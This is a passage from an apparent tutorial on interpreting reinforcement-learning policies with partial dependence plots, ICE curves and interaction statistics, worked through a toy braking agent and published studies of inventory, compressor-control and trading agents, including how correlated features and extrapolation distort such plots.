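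To judge whether a score was larger than chance would produce, they retrained the model on artificial data built to contain no interactions. That method needs labelled outcomes, which a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have. A simpler check is to train the agent several times and see whether $H^2$ stays high. This check matters most when features are correlated, because a model can then fit a curved effect of one feature by combining it with the other. That interaction is in the policy, but another training run might not reproduce it.

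### ICE curves

An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, is what remains of partial dependence without the averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one curve for each data point, with the plotted feature varying and all the others fixed at that point's values. The average of the curves is the partial dependence curve. ("Conditional" refers to these fixed values, and has nothing to do with conditional averaging.) For the braking agent, the curves for distance are:

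| Speed and road in the background state | Far | Near | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, dry | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Slow, wet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fast, dry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fast, wet | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each of the four curves represents two background states that differ only in their original distance. At each speed, the wet-road and dry-road curves are parallel, so road condition doesn't interact with distance. Speed does interact with distance, because the fast curves are three times as steep as the slow ones. The average rises by 0.4, which doesn't match the rise for any single state. In other agents, opposite slopes can cancel out in the average.

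Differences in slope are hard to see when hundreds of curves sit at different heights. Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred curves, which subtract each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature, so that all the curves meet there. When the braking agent's curves are centred at "far", they reach 0.2 or 0.6 at "near", and colouring them by speed separates the two groups completely. Another of their plots shows the slope of every curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. In a model of Boston house prices, the slopes for the age of the homes were close to zero up to an age of about 60. Above that age, some were positive and others negative, which showed where the interaction occurred. Slopes are useless for an agent's greedy action because it stays constant and then jumps.

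ICE curves require no extra queries, since step 5 has already produced every value. With two plotted features, however, each background state has a surface instead of a curve, and 1,000 heat maps are too many to read. It is more practical to subtract each surface's average and then plot the standard deviation across states in each cell. For the braking agent, this standard deviation is zero everywhere because a wet road raises all four cells equally. Large values would mean that the plotted pair interacts with some third feature.

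### Uncertainty from the background sample

A different sample of states would give a somewhat different plot, even for the same trained agent. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, estimate this uncertainty from the spread of the individual outputs. With $n$ independent background states, the standard error at one point of the plot is

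$$SE(x_S) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(x_S, x_C^{(i)}) - \widehat{PD}_S(x_S)\Big)^2}$$

For large samples, a 95% band extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the samples come from rollouts, the band should come from resampling whole episodes instead. Even 1,000 resamplings need no new queries because the outputs are already stored. On a two-feature plot, the standard errors can go in a second heat map next to the first.

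The error in the height of a plot can be much larger than the error in its shape, because unplotted features that don't interact with the plotted ones only shift the whole plot up or down. Heiß and colleagues prove that, for a single feature, subtracting the curve's average height removes all sampling error if the feature has no interactions, and otherwise leaves a variance that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The same reasoning applies to a pair of features that doesn't interact with the rest. Analysts should therefore centre resampled plots before judging whether their shape is stable.

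### Uncertainty from training

Retraining an agent with a different random seed can produce a different policy and a different plot. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random exploration, among other things. Adding more background states does not reduce this variation.

Molnar and colleagues distinguish the partial dependence of one fitted model from that of the learning procedure, which is the average over all the models the procedure might produce. The band from the previous formula applies only to the fitted model, which is enough for a company describing the particular agent it is about to deploy. A claim such as "this training method produces agents that brake harder at short distances" is about the learning procedure, so supporting it requires several trained agents. The 2021 preprint of the same paper lists weight initialization and randomness in neural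 network training among the sources of variation between models.

For $m$ trained agents with partial dependence values $\widehat{PD}_1, \dots, \widehat{PD}_m$ at some point of the plot, they estimate the variance of the average $\overline{PD}$ as

$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(\widehat{PD}_k - \overline{PD}\big)^2$$

The correction $c$ is zero if every model has its own fresh data. If all the models come from resamples of one dataset, they are too similar, and $c$ is the test set size divided by the training set size. In simulations without the correction, bands meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the resampling method. With the correction, they did so 80% to 98% of the time, and with fresh data for every model, 95% of the time.

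An agent that learns in a simulator collects new experience in every run, so its training resembles the case with fresh data. In offline reinforcement learning, all the agents learn from one fixed dataset. Changing only the seed then leaves out the uncertainty about the dataset itself, and resampling the dataset requires the correction.

Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits. Their bands were wide with fewer than 10 and hardly narrowed beyond 20. Training a large agent 15 times can take a lot of compute, but the variation between training runs may be larger than the variation from the choice of background data. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues, with tree models deliberately tuned to overfit, the choice of background data caused only about 3% of the variance in a partial dependence curve, and differences between the fitted models caused the rest. These were supervised models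 retrained on new data, so the proportions for an agent could be quite different.

A band around the average can also hide what individual agents do. Suppose that, with an obstacle near and the vehicle fast, five of ten trained agents command 0.6 and the other five 1.4. The average is 1.0 and its 95% band runs from about 0.7 to 1.3, which contains none of the ten values. Thin lines for the individual agents, all computed from one background sample and with the average drawn on top, would reveal the two groups. For two-feature plots, small heat maps of the individual agents can be shown side by side. Another option is a map of how many agents prefer braking to coasting in each cell.

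## Reading the plot and what such plots have revealed

Most partial dependence plots of a policy are made up of steps, slopes, plateaus and, when they show two features, diagonal boundaries. The obvious reading of each shape is often right, but it can mislead because the plot averages over many background states, and quite different policies can have the same average.

### Thresholds and slopes

A sudden step usually means that the agent changes its behaviour at a threshold. Suppose an agent brakes in every background state when the obstacle is within 20 metres and coasts in all of them when it is farther away. The share of states in which it brakes then drops from 1 to 0 at 20 metres. The spacing of the plot's grid limits how precisely this threshold can be located. If the nearest grid values are 15 and 25 metres, the threshold could be anywhere between them, and a line joining the two points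 makes the change look gradual.

A gradual slope can also come from an agent that always switches abruptly. Suppose the braking vehicle can only brake or coast, and brakes whenever its speed is at least as high as its distance:

| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | Share of states with braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | brake | brake | brake | 1.00 |
| $d=2$ | coast | brake | brake | 0.67 |
| $d=3$ | coast | coast | brake | 0.33 |

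At any given speed, the agent makes at most one sharp switch as the distance grows. The share falls in a straight line because the plot averages over switches that happen at different distances, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent eases off gradually. ICE curves would show the separate steps.

The height of a step is an average too, so the jump in any single state may be larger or smaller.

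### Diagonal boundaries

In a heat map over distance and speed, the same brake-or-coast rule has a diagonal boundary because the agent compares the two features. If the boundary ran parallel to the speed axis, only distance would matter. An L-shaped boundary means two conditions must both hold, such as an obstacle within 10 metres and a speed above 5 metres per second.

The slope of a diagonal boundary shows how much of one feature offsets a change in the other. In the original braking policy, $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$, an extra unit of speed raises the command as much as an extra unit of distance lowers it. The command is therefore 0.5 whenever distance and speed are equal. Calculating the slope from the axis values is more reliable than judging it by eye, because the angle on the page depends on how the software scales the axes.

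With real units on the axes, the boundary can suggest what rule the agent has learned. A straight line from zero through 20 metres at 10 metres per second would mean that the agent brakes when it is less than two seconds from a collision at its current speed, even if time to collision was not one of its inputs. If the boundary distance instead quadruples whenever the speed doubles, the rule resembles physical braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

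Diagonal contour lines are not evidence of an interaction. The original policy has no interaction, yet its contour lines are diagonal, parallel and evenly spaced. The brake-or-coast rule has an interaction because distance changes the action at speeds 1 and 2 but not at speed 3.

Averaging over a third feature can blur a diagonal boundary. If the agent brakes within two seconds of a collision on dry roads and within three seconds on wet ones, a band of intermediate colour appears between the two-second and three-second lines. In that band the agent brakes only on wet roads, so the share of states with braking equals the share of wet roads in the background sample. Its action in each state is certain, though the plot may make it look undecided.

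### Saturation

A curve may level off at one end because the action has reached a physical limit, such as a fully applied brake, or because the agent has learned to treat all distances beyond some point alike. Comparing the plateau with the known limit helps to tell these cases apart. Plotting the command before the limit is applied also helps, because it shows whether the agent is still responding to distance.

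The average command can level off well below the limit even when individual states have reached it. Suppose the brake command can't exceed 1, and in 30% of the background states the vehicle is stationary and the agent never brakes. The average then can't exceed 0.7. At a plateau of 0.7, the agent would be braking fully in the other 70% of states, and it would never issue a command of 0.7. A gentle bend before the plateau can also mislead, because it can result from averaging states that reach the limit at different distances.

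### Why a flat curve does not mean an unused feature

Suppose the braking agent brakes harder on wet roads than on dry ones when it is far from the obstacle, which starts the slowdown earlier. When it is near the obstacle, it brakes more gently on wet roads, which makes a skid less likely.

| | Dry road | Wet road | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Near | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
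| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If near and far states are equally common, the partial dependence on road condition is flat at 0.5, even though the road changes the command in every state. The ICE curves show the change, rising by 0.2 in far states and falling by 0.2 in near ones. The average is flat only because the background sample contains equal numbers of each. If three quarters of the states were far from the obstacle, a wet road would raise the average command by 0.1, and if three quarters were near, a wet road would lower the average by 0.1.

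Goldstein and colleagues showed this with simulated data and a boosted decision tree model. The partial dependence curve for one variable gave little sign that it mattered, but the individual curves rose or fell in roughly straight lines.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends checking for such effects with ICE curves, a two-feature plot, or separate partial dependence plots for groups defined by a second feature. Splitting the braking agent's background sample into near and far states would produce one rising curve and one falling curve, but splitting it by speed would produce two flat ones. Splitting the sample therefore requires a good guess about which feature to use, while ICE curves can reveal opposite slopes without one. Colouring the ICE curves by each of the other features in turn can then show which feature is responsible.

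If every ICE curve is flat, changing the feature alone has no effect in any of the sampled states. The feature may still matter in combination with another. Suppose an agent brakes only when two sensors both detect an obstacle, and the background sample comes from an empty road. Changing either sensor's reading alone has no effect, so both sets of ICE curves are flat. A two-feature plot would show braking in one of its four cells, the one where both sensors detect an obstacle.

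### Similar pictures with different meanings

Published plots of learned policies often look like partial dependence plots but show something else. A *slice* varies one feature while holding the others at a single set of values, so it is one ICE curve, sometimes for a state that the analyst made up. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls it a "ceteris paribus plot". An average over logged decisions groups the agent's recorded actions by the value of one feature, so it is a conditional average over the visited states. If a policy is built as a sum of functions, one for each feature, each function is an exact component of the policy and can be plotted directly.

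For the original braking policy and its log of nine states, these pictures give:

| Distance | Partial dependence | Slice at speed 1 | Average over logged decisions | Additive component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.2 |

The logged average falls by only about 0.07 per unit of distance, because the vehicle is usually slower when it is close. The other three agree on a fall of 0.2 only because this policy has no interaction. For the interacting policy, $0.1\,v\,(4-d)$, the slope of a slice depends on the speed chosen for it, and there is no additive component to plot.

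### Thresholds in control and inventory policies

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, drew slices for an agent that controls air compressors. They trained it in a simulation based on measurements from a tool factory. For each slice, they held the tank pressure at one of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. They chose these inputs by hand to check whether the agent's responses made physical sense, including in extreme situations.

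At the lower pressures, the agent increased the compressors' output as forecast demand rose. The response was smooth with a single variable-speed compressor, but the curves had steps with three compressors, which Bezold and colleagues interpret as the agent bringing in additional machines. A slice involves no averaging, so each step is a real switch in the policy.

But a slice only describes the situation that the analyst fixed. The policy also receives each compressor's current load, and the description of the test doesn't give the loads used. Although the loads mattered little in most configurations, SHAP ranked one compressor's load above the first forecast value in the configuration with three compressors and a forecast of three time steps. The steps in the plot might therefore occur at different levels of demand if the loads changed. A partial dependence plot would average over the loads,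 but if those levels did shift, averaging would blur the steps into a slope. The system's upper limit was also 8 bar, so three of the five pressures describe situations that the agent is supposed to prevent.

Thresholds also matter in managing stock. A traditional base-stock rule orders just enough to restore a warehouse's inventory position (roughly, its stock on hand and on order, minus what it owes customers) to a fixed level. If the level is 20, a position of 12 leads to an order of 8, and a position of 20 or more leads to no order. A plot of order size against inventory position therefore falls by one for each added unit until the position reaches 20, then stays at zero.

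Ziegner, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned policies with a benchmark of this kind in simulated networks of warehouses and shops. They ran each supply chain for 100,000 periods and plotted orders against inventory positions. In a scenario with four stock points, orders from all five types of agent fell to zero as the inventory position rose, partly resembling the benchmark. The policies differed in how steeply orders fell and in the position at which they reached zero. These differences may affect costs, since the agents' best runs there cost between 4% and 11% less than the benchmark.

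These are logged decisions, so they show what the agents ordered in situations that came up. If a warehouse tends to run low when the shops it supplies are also low, an agent that sees every location's inventory position could be responding to the warehouse's position or the shops'. Partial dependence would vary the warehouse's position while leaving the shops' positions as they were in the sample. The logged plot still better describes the orders a supplier would actually receive.

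### Cancellation in learned policies

Flat curves are easier to interpret in an additive policy, where the effect of one feature can't depend on another. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023) trained such a policy for a three-stage supply chain. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. The agent had 33 inputs: the inventory at each stage and the 30 orders it had placed over the previous ten time steps.

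For the stage farthest from the customer, the three inventory levels contributed almost nothing to the size of the next order, while past orders contributed the most. Because the model is additive, opposite effects can't have cancelled out, as they might in the partial dependence curves of an ordinary network. The policy therefore makes little use of the inventory levels at that stage. Siems and colleagues find this reasonable, since past orders indicate how many goods are still on their way.

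In the curves for the stage nearest the customer, a large order in the previous step increased the next one, but the effect saturated, which prevented excessively large orders. A large order seven steps earlier had the opposite effect. Siems and colleagues suggest that a large recent order may be a sign of unmet demand. They plotted these curves for one of their 20 trained agents, with shading to show how often the agent met each value. The curves are exact for that agent, but retraining might change them.

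Excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, the additive agents earned an average reward of 793 over 60-step episodes, compared with 730 for agents with an ordinary network. In longer episodes of up to 420 steps, the additive agents eventually lost money while the ordinary ones stayed profitable. Siems and colleagues suspect that stable behaviour requires interactions between features, but they didn't test this. If they are right, policies that can be plotted exactly may be too simple for the task.

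Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, found a kind of cancellation that doesn't require an interaction. Their Q-learning agents had to sell a large block of shares in a simulated stock market without lowering the price too much. The state consisted of the time left, the shares left, the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and the number of shares wanted at the best buying price. They trained three agents with a small Q-table, which had five bins per feature (625 possible states), and three with a larger table with more bins per feature.

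They then averaged the greedy actions over groups of states. Agents with the small table sold more per trade early in the episode, when many shares were left, than late in the episode, when few were left. Agents with the larger table sold about the same amount in both situations. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that these agents ignored both time and inventory.

When Dicks and Gebbie plotted time and inventory separately, they found that all the agents sold more when less time remained and when more shares remained. Over an episode, the shrinking time pushes sales up and the shrinking inventory pushes them down. For the larger table, these effects were about equal. The braking agent's effects cancel in the same way. Its command is 0.5 for both a near, slow vehicle and a far, fast one, although distance and speed each change it by 0.2 per unit. Comparing only two opposite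 corners of a heat map can hide such effects, so one has to look at the whole map, or at least all four corners.

The trading averages are close to partial dependence because they weight every table entry in a group equally and pick the greedy action before averaging. They can differ from it because the Q-table contains only states that the agent reached in training, and some states, such as a large inventory with little time left, were rare. The mix of spreads and buying volumes can therefore vary from group to group, which may explain some of the difference between groups.

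### Patterns left by incomplete training

Selling more makes sense when the spread is narrow and buyers want many shares at the best price. One of Dicks and Gebbie's small-table agents learned to do this, but another, which had fewer shares to sell, did not. The agents with the larger table sold more when the spread was wide and buyers wanted few shares, so the plot, read literally, shows a preference for bad market conditions.

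Dicks and Gebbie offer another explanation, which they describe as speculation. All the agents learned to sell less per trade as training went on. About 60% of the observed spreads fell into the narrowest bin, so the agents updated their estimates for narrow spreads more often. Their estimates for wide spreads lagged behind, which left larger sales in those states. Dicks and Gebbie's plots of average actions during training fit this account, since many of the averages were still falling at the end. An analyst with saved copies of an agent from several stages of training can draw the partial dependence plot for each copy to check whether the curve is still changing.

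The inventory plots are also harder to interpret in rare states. At very low and very high inventory positions, most of the policies' orders varied more between similar positions. Ziegner and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited experience of such states. The variation could also come from differences in the other locations' stock, which a plot against one position doesn't show. ICE curves for one trained agent would show whether the other positions matter, and retraining would show whether the irregularities recur.

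Bezold and colleagues examined an agent whose training was deliberately stopped after five iterations. SHAP ranked one compressor's load as the agent's most influential input, ahead of the pressure and the forecast, which dominated in most of the fully trained agents. An accurate explanation of such a policy can still reveal nothing about how to control compressors.

### Partial dependence applied directly

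Published plots that strictly show the partial dependence of a trained policy are hard to find. Explainable-RL comes close, but it averages the Q-values before choosing an action. *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024) uses standard partial dependence plots, but for a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. These plots show whether and how a movement command affects a particular state feature.

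One aim of that work is to find features that the robot can't influence, so that designers can remove them from the state. A flat curve would be weak evidence for removing a feature, because opposite effects in different states could have cancelled out.

Recent studies of agents more often use SHAP. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning based control strategy optimization* combines it with behaviour analysis for an agent that runs an industrial cooling system. *ReShap* (2026) applies it to Atari games, after a neural network compresses the screen images into 16 numbers. A partial dependence curve for one of those numbers would be easy to compute but hard to interpret, because they have no units.

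One can also plot SHAP values against the feature they belong to, as Bezold and colleagues did for their compressors. If the policy has no interactions and SHAP uses marginal averaging, the points lie exactly on the partial dependence curve minus its average height. For the original braking agent, the SHAP values for distance are 0.2, 0 and −0.2 at distances 1, 2 and 3. With an interaction, points at the same distance spread out vertically, though less than ICE curves do. In the interacting policy at distance 1, the SHAP value for distance ranges from 0.15 at speed 1 to 0.25 at speed 3, while ICE curves that are each shifted to average zero range from 0.1 to 0.3 there. The SHAP range is half as wide because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to speed.

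## How correlated features corrupt the plot

Suppose the braking agent has learned to slow down steadily as it approaches an obstacle. It then visits only three states: distance 3 at speed 3, distance 2 at speed 2, and distance 1 at speed 1. Its command is 0.5 in all three. Partial dependence still evaluates the policy at all nine combinations of distance and speed, including the six that the agent never visits.

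*Extrapolation* means querying a model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Training corrects a neural network's outputs only for the states in that data. Its outputs for other states are a by-product of those corrections and may not be sensible.

### A reversed curve

Suppose the network still follows the formula $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$ in seven of the nine states but gives arbitrary outputs in the other two. At distance 1 and speed 3 it outputs 0 instead of 0.9, and at distance 3 and speed 1 it outputs 1 instead of 0.1. The visited states are in bold.

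| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | Partial dependence | With the original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | **0.5** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| $d=2$ | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $d=3$ | 1 | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The curve for distance now rises, so a reader would conclude that the agent brakes harder when the obstacle is farther away. The curve for speed also reverses, from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Yet the agent drives exactly as before and earns the same total reward, because it never reaches either corner.

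The plot is still a correct average of the network's outputs, but it doesn't accurately describe how the agent drives. Whether the average should include impossible inputs depends on what the reader wants to know.

The error at any point on the curve is the share of queries that return wrong values, multiplied by their average error. At distance 1, one query in three is wrong by −0.9, which lowers the average by 0.3. The combination of distance 1 and speed 3 gets this weight because a third of the background states have speed 3, no matter how often speed 3 occurs at distance 1. The nine-state log from the first section has a weaker correlation, but the speeds occur in the same proportions, so it produces the same reversed curve.

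Finer grids don't help. If distance and speed each had 20 values and the agent again visited only the diagonal, 95% of the queries used to compute each point would be for states it never visits.

Correlated features can distort the plot more for some outputs than for others. A probability can be wrong by at most 1, so if 10% of the queries at one point on the plot go wrong, the average there moves by at most 0.1. Q-values and logits have no such limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. Someone could also deliberately build a model whose partial dependence plot hides how it behaves on real data.

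### Where a two-feature plot shows the error

Now let the agent also sense whether the road is wet, and let a wet road add 0.1 to every command. The background sample contains each of the three visited combinations of distance and speed twice, once on a dry road and once on a wet one. A plot over distance and road condition gives:

| | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
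| Wet road | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both rows rise with distance because both average over speed and so include the two bad corners. The second row repeats the error in the first, so their agreement does not confirm the trend.

A plot over distance and speed averages over road condition instead:

| | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| $d=2$ | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
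| $d=3$ | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Here the error is confined to two corners, where it is easy to see. One corner has a value of 0.05, while both cells next to it have 0.75. The other has a value of 1.05, while both cells next to it have 0.35. The values in the other seven cells still fall with distance and rise with speed.

It is therefore usually better to plot a feature against the one it is most correlated with than against an unrelated one. This works less well if a third feature is correlated with both. If the agent also received the vehicle's engine speed, the plot over distance and speed would average over engine speeds that don't match the vehicle's speed, and any cell could be wrong. Even when only the corners are wrong, the colours alone don't show whether the agent ever goes there. Marking the visited states on the plot shows this. ALE plots and M-plots instead stay close to observed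 states.

### Correlation alone does no harm

In the example with the three visited states, distance and speed are perfectly correlated, but partial dependence still had the right slope with the original outputs. This is because the policy is a function of distance plus a function of speed, and partial dependence recovers each function in such a sum up to a constant, even if the features are correlated.

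In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove that for linear models fitted by least squares, the partial dependence on a feature is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated. They conclude that plots become misleading only when correlated features are combined with a flexible model, such as a neural network.

This result guarantees that the plot matches the model. It doesn't guarantee that training could have produced only that model. All three of these policies command 0.5 in every visited state:

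| Policy | Change in partial dependence per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| $0.5 + 0.2(v-d)$ | −0.2 |
| $0.5 + 2(v-d)$ | −2.0 |
| $0.5 + 0.2(d-v)$ | +0.2 |

Each plot is accurate for its own policy, and none of the policies has an interaction. But if two features always move together, the agent's experience does not determine how the network should divide its response between them, so the division may depend on accidents such as the network's initial weights.

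Interaction between features causes a different problem, even in a network that extrapolates perfectly. For the interacting policy $0.1\,v\,(4-d)$, the partial dependence falls by 0.2 per unit of distance. But an agent that visits only the three diagonal states is at speed 1 near the obstacle, where the command falls by 0.1 per unit, and at speed 3 far from it, where the command falls by 0.3. Herbinger's thesis on such methods also distinguishes interactions from extrapolation as two reasons an average effect can fail to represent individual cases.

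The two problems can look alike, because bad outputs in the corners are also an interaction. Over all nine combinations, the squared H-statistic for distance and speed is 0 for the original policy and 0.82 for the corrupted one. Over the three visited states, it is undefined for both policies, because the command never varies there and the formula divides zero by zero. A high score for two correlated features may therefore come only from how the network extrapolates.

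### How trained models extrapolate

The two bad corners in the braking example were invented. Hooker and Mentch tested what real models do in such corners, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) published a later version of the work as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

In one simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the outcome was a feature, $x_1$, plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with $x_1$ (correlation parameter 0.9). Both features ranged from 0 to 1, and most of the 200 data points lay close to the diagonal. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on data of this kind. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ near the data, but on both features in the empty corners away from the diagonal.

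This happens because a decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. In the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, the right prediction is close to 1, but there are hardly any training points, so a box covering the corner has to extend until it reaches some. If it extends towards higher $x_2$, it reaches points where both features are high, and the tree predicts something close to 1. If it extends towards lower $x_1$, it reaches points where both are low, and the prediction is close to 0. The forest averages trees of both kinds, so in this corner it appears to respond to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect.

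Neural networks failed differently. Across 100 networks trained on the same kind of data, predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the data. Deep reinforcement learning also uses neural networks, so corrupted curves will probably differ from one trained agent to the next, even if the agents drive alike.

Hooker and Mentch's other simulation had 2,000 data points, and the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features, each with a weight of 1, were correlated, again with a parameter of 0.9. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffled its values among the data points and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling creates the same kind of unrealistic combinations as partial dependence.

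When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When two features were correlated, the forests and networks ranked that pair above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

The effect on the plots was milder than a reversal. Hooker and Mentch compared partial dependence curves over 50 simulations. The networks' curves varied more when the features were correlated, and some of their ICE curves strayed far from the true straight line. Random forests tend to flatten a curve near the ends of a feature's range. They seemed to do this less for the correlated features, so those features would look stronger than others with the same weight.

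Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test and got a milder result for neural networks. Shuffling inflated the importance of the correlated pair for random forests, but the networks' scores stayed close to those for independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forests. A network that has learned an almost perfectly linear function may extrapolate like a linear model, but there is less reason to expect this of a policy with thresholds or interactions.

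A model can predict real data accurately and still extrapolate terribly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted models to 506 records of Boston house values, which averaged about 22.5. A regression with terms for pairs of features explained 92% of the variation in the test data, more than their neural network or random forest did. SHAP, however, runs a model on inputs that mix features from different houses. For one house valued at 8.8, the regression predicted about −1,000 on one of these mixtures. One such prediction would lower a point on a partial dependence curve averaged over all 506 records by about 2.

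Extrapolation affected the network and the forest much less on these data, but the network's importance score for one feature was still about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with a method that keeps the shuffled data realistic.

### Hooker's weighted decomposition

Hooker described the underlying problem in 2007, in *Generalized functional anova diagnostics for high-dimensional functions of dependent variables*. When inputs depend on each other, common diagnostics can overemphasize a function's behavior in regions of very low probability. Hooker instead proposed a weighted form of functional ANOVA, which writes a function as the sum of a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair of features, and so on.

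Such a sum isn't unique without further conditions. As the textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* points out, one can choose almost any parts for the single features and let the highest-order interaction absorb whatever is left. Hooker's conditions favour parts that approximate the function well where data are common. For the braking agent, the single-feature version that Hooker and Mentch describe amounts to finding functions $g$ and $h$ that minimize

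$$\sum_{d,v} p(d,v)\,\big[f(d,v) - g(d) - h(v)\big]^2$$

where $p(d,v)$ is the share of states with that distance and speed.

This method recovers the right slope when applied to the corrupted policy and the log of nine states. Neither bad corner occurs in the log, so both have a weight of zero. The remaining states all follow the original formula, and $g(d) = -0.2d$ fits them exactly, apart from a constant. Partial dependence with the same log gives the reversed curve.

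If the agent visits only the three diagonal states, the method has no unique solution, because any $g$ fits perfectly if $h$ makes up the difference to 0.5. That is the right outcome, since those three states contain no information about the separate effects of distance and speed.

The method is harder to apply to a realistic agent. The weights require an estimate of how common each combination of features is, and Hooker and Mentch expect this estimate to be inaccurate when there are many features. Fitting the function $h$ is also a substantial modelling task, because it has to cover all the unplotted features at once. Hooker and Mentch mention a simpler approach of fitting a sum of single-feature curves to the model's outputs.

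### Why agents are prone to the problem

An agent's features usually describe one physical or economic system as it changes, so they tend to be correlated whatever the agent does. Speed, for example, determines how distance changes from one step to the next. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* lists highly correlated inputs and dynamical systems among the conditions that explanation methods struggle with, because researchers developed most of them for standard machine-learning tasks.

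Learning then strengthens the correlation. Early in training, the braking agent drives badly and is often close to an obstacle at high speed. As it improves, it stops reaching those states, but its network keeps changing, and new experience no longer corrects its outputs for them. Those outputs could therefore get worse while the driving gets better. A replay buffer slows this only while it still holds the old states. Someone investigating collisions would most want to know what the agent does in those states.

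The choice of inputs can make features depend on each other even more strongly. Stacked observations from successive steps are nearly the same, and derived features such as time to collision are calculated exactly from other inputs. Changing one of these inputs alone can easily produce an impossible state.

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide how much stock to order for simulated products. The agents' inputs have several of these ties. In the version where deliveries take several periods, an agent's state contains the stock on hand, the orders on their way, the last 32 periods of demand, and the product's price and costs. The orders on their way are the agent's own recent actions. Each period, they move one place closer to delivery, and the newest order takes the last place.

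Maggiar and colleagues set each product's purchasing cost to a random fraction of its price, so a product never costs more than it sells for. A partial dependence plot over price would change the price but not the cost, and so would query the policy on many products that sell at a loss. Past demands for the same product are also correlated, because some products sell far more than others. The distributions in the study imply a correlation of 0.6 between any two of them. Setting one of a slow-selling product's 32 past demands to a bestseller's level would create a history unlike almost any in the training data.

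### Visited states on an inventory policy's contours

Maggiar and colleagues' results also show what a policy can look like outside the states it visits. They trained on 40,000 simulated products and started each one with a random amount of stock so that the agent would experience a wider range of states. When deliveries take two periods, the only stock quantities that matter are the stock on hand and the stock due to arrive next period. They drew a contour plot of the order size for a single product over these two quantities and kept all the other inputs fixed, so the plot is a slice rather than a partial dependence plot.

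In theory, the best order should never increase when either quantity increases. The learned policy broke this rule in parts of the plot. Maggiar and colleagues marked the states that the agent visited during testing, which clustered in one region. They think this partly explains the violations, because the agent had little experience outside that region and little need to make good decisions there.

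The agents still performed well, so an analyst who judged the policy by its earnings would have no reason to suspect the plots. With a two-period delivery time, the agents earned 0.29% more than the better of two standard ordering rules, even though those rules used the true distribution of demand and the agents had to infer it from the last 32 periods. With a five-period delivery time, they earned 2.19% more. For that case, Maggiar and colleagues drew slices with the three other incoming orders set to zero, which the agent would rarely face, and odd behaviour was more frequent.

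A contour plot with the visited states marked lets a reader discount the regions the policy never visits. A partial dependence curve for the stock on hand would average across the whole plot, mixing unvisited states with visited ones. If the policy orders too much in a state that never occurs, the curve rises at that stock level, but it doesn't show that this state caused the rise.

Maggiar and colleagues treat the odd regions as a potential problem, because a change in demand could push stock levels out of their usual range and leave the agent acting in states where it never learned to make good decisions. They therefore propose building known properties of good ordering rules into the policy's training. This might also make the policy's plots more trustworthy in states the agent seldom visits.

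## Checking for the problem and choosing another plot

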